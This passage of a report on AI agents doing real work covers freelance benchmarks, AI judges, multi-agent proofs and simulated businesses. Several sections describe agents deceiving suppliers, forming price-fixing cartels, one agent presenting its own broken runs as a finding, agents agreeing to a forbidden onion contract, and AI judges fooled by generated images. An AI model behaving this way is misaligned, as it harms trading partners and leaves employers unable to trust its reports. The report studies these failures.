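Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one of the first accepted deliverables, a simple data visualisation for the web. The judges found it at least as good as the professional's. The project suited a language model because it consisted entirely of code, but Mazeika and colleagues note that such work makes up only a small share of remote labour. Agents also did well early on at some audio and image jobs, such as creating effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the backing track, and designing logos.

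Fable 5 designed a far better engagement ring than earlier agents had, but the Center concluded that no client would accept the design as finished work. The client's ring had a rectangular emerald-cut stone, and the brief asked for the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends. Working from a photograph and a table of specifications, the agent had to produce a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. On closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone in Fable 5's design were rounded and crude.

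Failures in 2025 were often much more basic. In about 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next.

### Longer projects were no harder

In METR's tests, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center looked for this pattern in the index but found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased, so a time horizon would be meaningless for this mix of projects. The kind of work seems to matter more. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, and at play-testing a real-time game. Yet they finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would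 take a person hours.

Length may still make projects harder for agents. The projects differ in kind as well as length, and if many of the long ones are in fields where agents do well, the two effects could cancel out. Testing this would require comparing short and long projects within each field, but the index has only about ten projects per field. The Center also expects that the pattern may change as models improve. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply METR's chart to work outside software. Whether an agent could handle the bookkeeper's month of work may depend less on the 167 hours it takes than on whether it includes a short task that agents can't do, such as recognising a customer's habits.

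### AI judges are too generous

Human judging is expensive, so the Center tried to replace it with an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. When tested on two newer models, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the 8.33% that people had accepted. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

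For example, one client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements of a bathroom, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge can discover this only by inspecting the model in a 3D program, and operating such programs was among the things agents did worst. The critic that helps the working agent is also an agent, so it can miss the same faults.

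Agents have since become better at operating software. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task. Newer AI judges may therefore be harder to fool. An employer who wanted to rely on one would still have to test it against human judges first, and again with each new model, because the July judge had worked well on the models its makers used to adjust it.

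### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Employees often get much less than the complete brief that comes with a freelance project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on work its own staff do regularly, and judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. The agents have to gather context and use tools as well as produce the result (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tests covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

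Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round of these Epoch Automation Reports. On average, they met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to assess an employee's work. Epoch would hand a task over to AI at 100%, which no task reached. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision if it had come from a person.

The items that agents met may also have been the easy ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that they did 65% of the work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent can meet most of the items, such as running the experiment and writing up the results, and still produce a report whose main conclusion is false. In a graphics task,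 Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

In November, Epoch tested a new group of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 had just met clients' standards on 41% of the freelance projects.

However, Epoch's results understate how much of its work AI has taken over, because the group removes tasks that agents have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed all of his tasks. Eleven tasks from one small research organisation can't represent office work in general, but few other tests measure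 agents against an employer's own standard.

### Why the scores differ so much

Results vary by test. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Mazeika and colleagues report that by late 2025 models were close to human parity on GDPval, while the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, which also tests digital work outside programming. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well-defined and self-contained to show that AI can automate a whole profession.

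Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long professional tasks with answers that a program can check. An agent might have to turn a company's annual report into a structured table, work out legal fees from a billing register, or find out why a payment system is failing. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, fully completing 45.9% of the tasks. With partial credit, it scores 77.4%.

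GPT-6 Astra has taken three of these tests, so differences between its scores come mostly from the tests and the set-ups.

| Test | What the agent gets | Who or what judges | What counts | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Full brief and files | Three people | Whole project | 20.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A task and a prepared computer | A program | Whole task | 42.6% |
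| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | A task and a prepared computer | A program | Partial credit | 73.1% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A task, with context to gather | Epoch, by its standards for staff | Partial credit | 65% |

Partial credit has the largest effect, adding about 30 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam for the same work. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 92% chance of meeting each one. It will average 92% with partial credit but meet every requirement in only 19% of projects (0.92^20). If the chance rises to 96%, the partial-credit score gains four points, while the share of flawless projects more than doubles, to 44%. Steady progress can therefore go unnoticed for a long time under a client's all-or-nothing standard and then look sudden. Fable 5.2's results look much like this example. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work that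 uses a rubric, it scored 66.1% against 61.5% for Fable 5.1, while its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

The choice of judge also affects which tasks a test can include. Agents' Last Exam needs answers that a program can compare with a reference, such as a total or a list of genetic variants. This excludes much of the work that depends on taste, such as designing the prongs on a ring. People can judge that work, but they are slower than a program, and a project that satisfies three judges might not satisfy the client.

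Complete briefs, by contrast, raise agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. Upwork freelancers wrote the briefs for jobs they had already finished, and the researchers checked that each one contained enough information. The briefs therefore already include whatever the freelancers originally had to ask the client. Epoch's agents had to look for more of the information they needed, and had particular trouble inferring an unwritten standard from examples.

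A test's results also depend on which fields it covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, as it says GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields where its researchers expect the strongest models to have the most effect, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, though safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks lower both scores. GDPx is useful for comparing the best models, but whether agents could replace most workers depends on ordinary work, and the fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are chosen in a way that fits that question better. Ordinary-sounding work can still be hard for agents. On MBABench 2.0, which Snorkel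 AI also lists, they build financial models in spreadsheets, and GPT-6 Astra leads with only 15.8%.

Outsiders can't examine most of the Remote Labor Index because 230 of its 240 projects are private, to keep developers from training on them. In its benchmark reviews, Epoch AI gives the index the verdict "Not enough info".

### What a score of 100% would mean

An agent that scored 100% on the Remote Labor Index would be more dependable than most freelancers. People would probably score lower, because a second professional given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. A perfect score would also show that agents can meet a professional standard in 23 quite different fields, including several where the first agents produced childlike drawings and empty files. A client with a clear brief would then have little reason to hire a person for the sake of quality. Using the agent might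 not save money, though, since the client may still have to check the work.

But the index leaves out much of what people do in jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that requires talking with the client (such as tutoring), teamwork (such as project management), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking). Such a test could include the plumbing supplier's bookkeeping only as separate tasks, such as "reconcile these statements for March". It would not check whether an agent noticed the missing tax form or knew when to hold back a reminder. A separate test, HiL-Bench, measures whether agents recognise that information is missing and ask the right question. Scale Labs lists a best score of 79.7%, for Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, and 65.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

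The index can also be too strict. A real client who disliked the ring's prongs could ask for better ones, and the agent might fix them in minutes, but the index counts that project as a failure. If clients were willing to send work back, an agent with an automation rate of 41% could therefore satisfy more than 41% of them, though they would be doing some of the supervision.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared. People who did sums for a living could move to jobs that the electronic calculator couldn't do, but workers displaced by such an AI would probably lose that option. The argument assumes that the AI has not overfitted to the kinds of work in the test. Keeping the test projects private prevents developers from training on them, but developers can buy similar projects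 on Upwork, as the researchers did for about $41 each. A model trained on many thousands of these might score 100% and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job.

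## What happens when agents work for days with little help?

A freelance project ends with one delivery, but a job goes on for months. Companies have now let agents pursue a single goal for days or weeks in mathematics, programming and retail. They have done best when a program could check the result, and much worse when they had to judge it themselves.

### Three proofs

In 2026, agents completed three very large mathematical projects, all using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

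The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working together proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

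OpenAI's staff acted much like research managers. They chose the problem and told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved one about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best insights and share them with other groups, including the one that found the proof.

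Mathematicians had supplied an important idea earlier. Most experts thought the outside force made no difference, but Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realising that it might be enough to break the equations. The magazine reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were building on this idea, and that OpenAI's solution follows a similar method. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress, which OpenAI denies.

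Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so the agents had a human proof to follow. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions about which tasks to do first. According to his laboratory at Columbia University, DAPLab (2026), he and his collaborators had also built Prove2Me, the platform that kept track of which statements depended on which.

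Anthropic later repeated the feat without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team. At the $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost about $80,000. But the second team had a head start, because people gave it the final theorem, 59 milestones on the way to it, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. It could work without a supervisor partly because so much of the plan was in place.

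Axiom Math, a start-up, took on the longest proof in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The staff gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents the blueprint and names 31 contributors.

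The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. In the most serious case, a published argument relied on a false claim. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that Axiom repaired the gap with Lyons and Solomon, two specialists in the field. So Axiom's staff supplied the plan and direction, and outside experts helped with the hardest correction.

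Even so, the project needed little human labour. If all 31 contributors had worked on it full time for 24 days, they would have spent about two person-years. Fifteen people had earlier taken six years to formalise just one theorem from the classification (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). Agents can therefore replace a lot of human labour long before they can work without a person in charge.

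### How a checker keeps a long run on course

A checker keeps errors from accumulating. The first Fermat proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. If agents got each one right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked, the chance of a flawless proof would be 0.999^29,500, or less than one in a trillion. If Lean rejected every faulty attempt, agents could succeed in only half their attempts and still finish. Assuming the attempts are independent, about 29 theorems would lack a proof after ten attempts at each (29,500/2^10), and probably none would after twenty. Lean's checks also show which theorems are still unproved, so the agents don't build on a mistake.

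Someone still has to check that the agents proved the right thing. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which might not be the one people had in mind. Anthropic therefore used another program to compare its statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Lean's main library. That was possible because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means.

The checker also makes it easier to divide the work, because one agent can use another's theorem without reading the proof. 韩 describes a project led by Tsinghua University in which agents formalised part of the classification. Their network had 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. That is an average of about 66 statements per level, enough to keep dozens of agents busy at once. Much of the work consists of shorter tasks, so a run of 1,000 agents for 28.7 hours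 doesn't show that one agent could stay on track for 28,700 hours. Somebody or something still has to keep the tasks consistent with each other.

Some software projects have a similar check. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a chip can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that needs no human judge.

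Agents did badly when the product had to be enjoyable. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game for a web browser. Some swarms could organise themselves, some had fixed roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. The games were all bad however the swarms were organised, with baffling controls and a pace no human could follow. Newer models coordinated better, merging most of their proposed changes, while Claude Opus 4.6 agents left most of theirs unmerged. The researchers concluded that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

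### Running a shop

Profit is a clear measure of a shop's success, but it arrives weeks after the decisions that led to it. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon's staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

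Claudius lost money. It found suppliers quickly, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that almost all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

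The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, opened branches in New York and London and had few loss-making weeks. Staff had given it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

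Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. The agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee stepped in. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, both to stack shelves and to resolve problems with customers.

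Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* were less friendly customers and did more damage. When Anthropic let them test the shop, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent had started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports.

Andon Labs later opened real shops and cafes run by agents, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. One of its retail agents, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) in sales, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. That figure doesn't show whether Mona made a profit, and it knowingly lost money on one event for publicity.

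The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents open-ended goals rather than a business to run. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. In spring 2025, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity over several weeks, with viewers offering advice in the chat. They later spent hours on a contact list that didn't exist, then organised a gathering in a San Francisco park that drew 23 people.

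### A simulated year

Real shops are hard to compare because their customers differ. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives every model the same simulated vending machine to run for a year. Each agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, pay daily fees, and handle late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money in the bank at the end.

| Model | Average final balance, September 2026 |
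|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

All of these models made money, so they can keep a simple business going for a simulated year. But Epoch AI notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best result. That estimate is a calculation, and a human player may never have achieved it. Progress is also uneven, as Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5 and Opus 4.7.

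Some of the profit came from dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it instructs models to do whatever it takes to make money, and few employers would give that instruction.

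Newer models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable 5 used deceptive tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely given up, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three models Andon tested in September did not collude.

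### Lost context and little learning

A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The record of a long run outgrows this window, so the scaffold has to replace older parts with summaries, or the agent has to keep notes. The longest run in the Tsinghua project lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of these summaries, each of which can drop a detail that matters later.

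Agents now keep track of long projects better than they used to. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's theorem, agents soon lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved that with a shared map of the unfinished theorems. By November, 1,000 agents could coordinate using just an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. But mathematics is an easy case because an agent can list exactly which theorems are unproved. During a conversation about margins, the bookkeeper remembered that a supplier had changed its prices in March. To do the same, an agent would have needed to note the change before anyone knew it would matter.

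Information also gets lost between agents. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the ones all four shared pointed to the wrong option. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The best model has closed most of the gap between groups and a single agent, but a firm would still do better to give one agent all the information when there is little enough for it to handle.

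Agents' ability to learn on the job has improved less. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they normally don't change while the model works. An agent can therefore learn during a run only by recording lessons and rereading them. Claudius had a tool for keeping notes but still went back to offering discount codes. Most of the lessons that improved the shop came from Anthropic's staff, who turned them into rules and better tools. The system in the Tsinghua project recorded failed approaches so that agents wouldn't repeat them, but a failed proof is much easier to recognise than an unwise discount.

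Agents have clearly become less gullible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. The journalists might still have fooled Mythos 5, because they could keep trying new stories until one worked.

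### Overrating the work and stopping early

Agents often overestimate the quality of their work. A developer who writes as rjcorwin had Fable 5 build a game almost continuously for 48 hours. In rjcorwin's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, cars drove sideways and a boat sat in a yard, and the agent couldn't detect any problem until its user pointed it out. Fable 5.2 is better at visual work, so it might catch some of these mistakes. But Hong found in November that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff.

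Having a second agent review the first works poorly if both make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when they miss errors independently, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Some nights the two congratulated each other for hours on their "eternal transcendence". The agents in Anthropic's swarms also made similar choices. In one early run, 18 of 30 independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. Better models don't remove this weakness, but a firm could reduce it by using models from different developers.

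Agents can also stop too early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on what to do when the model ends its turn before finishing the work, and when it grows more cautious during a task. During the 28.7-hour Fermat run, the scaffold sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

An agent that stops early can be worse than one that fails outright if the employer isn't watching it. If the bookkeeper can't finish the payroll because a driver's tax form is missing, she tells the owner. If an agent stopped partway without warning, the owner would learn about it from the unpaid driver.

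### When many agents behave alike

Most firms that replaced workers with agents would run many at once, so a habit that is harmless in one agent could do damage when many share it. In another of its swarm experiments, Anthropic had agents share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

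Agents also readily fixed prices. Anthropic had between three and eight of them compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct way to communicate, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny. A firm that tested its agents one at a time would miss both problems, because they appear only when several agents interact.

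Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common rules might prevent some of these failures. The Fermat team's shared database served a similar purpose, but the sellers used their private channel to fix prices. The Fermat team could share its results freely because Lean would reject a false proof no matter how many agents endorsed it. A team that writes market research or answers customers has no such safeguard, so if one agent cites a made-up source, the others may repeat it.

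## When does it pay to replace a worker rather than help one?

An agent that makes mistakes can still save an employer money if catching the mistakes is cheap. Suppose an employer lets an agent try a piece of work first, checks the result, and hires a person only if the result is unacceptable. Let a be the agent's cost, r the verification cost (what it costs to find out whether the work is acceptable), p the chance that it is acceptable, and H the price of having a person do it. The employer always pays a + r, and also pays H when the agent fails, so the expected cost is a + r + (1 − p)H. That is less than H when

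p > (a + r)/H

Projects in the Remote Labor Index have a mean price of $600, and the Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If checking the agent's work costs nothing, trying the agent first breaks even at a success rate of 150/600, or 25%. Fable 5 produced acceptable work on about 16% of the projects, so a client who spent $150 on it before turning to a professional would have paid $655 on average, $55 more than by hiring the professional first. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41%, the average cost falls to $502. The client then saves money if checking costs less than about $98, the price of about two hours of an accountant's time at $50 an hour.

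### What the averages hide

The $150 is a ceiling, which the Center chose so that most projects would finish below it. Fable 5.2 may have had a different budget. If the average spend were $75, the break-even rate would halve to 12.5%, and even Fable 5 would have saved about $20 per project before the cost of checking its work.

The mean price is also misleading, because a few expensive projects raise it. At the median price of $200, an agent that spends $150 per attempt has to succeed 75% of the time to break even. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. They did in the index's first round, where the six projects that the best agent completed were worth $287 on average, less than half the mean. If Fable 5.2's 99 accepted projects were also worth $287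 each, they would have saved clients about $28,400, while 240 attempts at $150 would have cost $36,000. The agent breaks even only if the accepted projects are worth at least $364 on average.

An employer who can predict which tasks the agent will succeed at can avoid paying for attempts that are likely to fail. The rule also assumes that the professional's work is always acceptable and that a failed attempt is worthless. In practice, people's work needs checking too, and a professional may be able to finish what the agent started. Both points favour the agent, but delay counts against it, because a client with a deadline may not have time for a second attempt.

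The most important assumption is that the checker never misses a bad result. Suppose the checker misses one bad result in ten, and each miss costs the employer L. The expected cost becomes a + r + (1 − p)(0.9H + 0.1L). With Fable 5.2's figures and free checking, the $98 saving disappears once L exceeds about $2,270. A crude prong on a ring might cost the jeweller less than that. A payroll error that leads to a tax penalty could easily cost more, so the bookkeeper's employer has more reason than the jeweller to keep a person on the job, even if the agent is equally accurate at both jobs.

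### The price of a person with an agent

The rule so far compares an agent with a person working alone, but a professional can use an agent too. If spending $150 on computing lets the professional work twice as fast and charge half as much for labour, the human price falls from $600 to $450 and the break-even rate rises to 33%. Fable 5.2 would then save money only if checking cost less than $36. If the professional worked three times as fast, the price would be $350 and the break-even rate 43%, so handing the project to the agent first would lose money.

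The best-known measurements of how much AI speeds people up are METR's trials with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, although they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Part of the slowdown came from checking the AI's work. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models on sale in late 2026.

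METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true gains were probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers stayed out because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

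Later estimates are higher but have no control group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People can do much more of what AI makes easy, such as building a dashboard, without doing much more of what their employer needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the overestimates in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

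In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. In early December 2026, METR's front page listed no newer developer trial. The answer in the freelance example reverses within the range from 1.4 to 3, so an employer would need to time its own staff before deciding.

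### Why firms may stop short of full automation

Employers can also divide a task between an agent and a person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much of the task a firm should automate. Making an AI system more accurate takes more data, computing power and training, and each improvement costs more than the last, while less human work is left to save. The firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would replace.

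Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for a task, and people handle whatever the AI gets wrong. A system with a 20% error rate costs $1,000 a year, and each halving of the error rate doubles the cost. Going from 20% to 10% costs another $1,000 and saves $5,000 of labour. Going from 10% to 5% costs another $2,000 and saves $2,500. The next halving would cost another $4,000 and save only $1,250, so the firm stops at 5% and keeps people to handle the remaining errors. But if a hundred firms share the same system, each pays a hundredth of the cost, and each further halving saves money until the error rate reaches about 0.6%.

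Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting parts, and used a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to estimate how accurately each task must be done. In the model, firms building their own systems found it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. That share rose sharply when the whole economy could use one system, and firms that adopted it typically automated most of the task.

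The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That conclusion is weaker for general-purpose agents because Anthropic and OpenAI pay to train a model once and sell it to every kind of employer, which is much closer to the shared system than to the single firm. People might keep a small part of each task indefinitely, but 1% of the work wouldn't keep many of them employed.

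Handing work back and forth between people and AI also costs money. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a series of steps that people can do by hand or with AI's help, or that AI can do in an unbroken chain. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of processing an invoice for $1 each. A person can do the second for $3, while AI's extra errors bring its cost for that step to $4. Someone has to check AI output, at $5 a time, whenever it passes to a person or leaves the process. If the person does the second step, two checks are needed and the total is $15. If AI does all three steps, one check is needed and the total is $11. It is therefore cheaper to give AI the second step, even though the person does that step for less. Demirer and colleagues find this pattern in existing data, where AI is more likely to do a step if it also does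 the neighbouring ones.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

An employer that automates a task may still end up employing more people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard framework for analyzing this, which *Tasks at Work* (2026) also uses. In it, firms assign each task needed for production to people or to capital, such as machines and software. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, uses this framework to describe the effects of automation. Capital takes over tasks that people used to do, which is the displacement effect. But cheaper production can raise demand for the product, and so for the people who do the remaining tasks. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

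In the simplest version, an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. If people do 60 of them, they receive 60% of income. If agents take over six of those, the labour share falls to 54%, and total pay falls too unless output grows by more than 11% (60/54). An agent that is 16% cheaper than a person, as Fable 5.2 is in the freelance example before the cost of checking its work, lowers the economy's costs by only about 1% when it takes over 6% of the work, far too little to make up for the displacement. Workers therefore lose more from an agent that is barely worth using than from one that does the same tasks almost for free, because both displace the same amount of labour but the first raises output much less. Six new tasks for people would raise their share to 57% (60 of 106).

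Which tasks are automated first depends partly on pay. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because a union bargained for it. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) shows that automation targets these workers' tasks, which makes wage losses larger. The replacement rule also favors automating these tasks. If an agent costs $150 and checking is free, the break-even success rate is 33% for a worker who charges $450 and 25% for one who charges $600 for identical work. Some of the employer's saving is then a transfer from the worker, so society gains less than the employer does.

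The hopeful part of the framework is the creation of new tasks, but nothing in it guarantees that there will be enough of them or that they will go to people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes Import AI, is betting that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new advantages over them. He doesn't measure how fast people are finding those advantages, which is much harder to observe than benchmark scores.

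### A job with ten tasks

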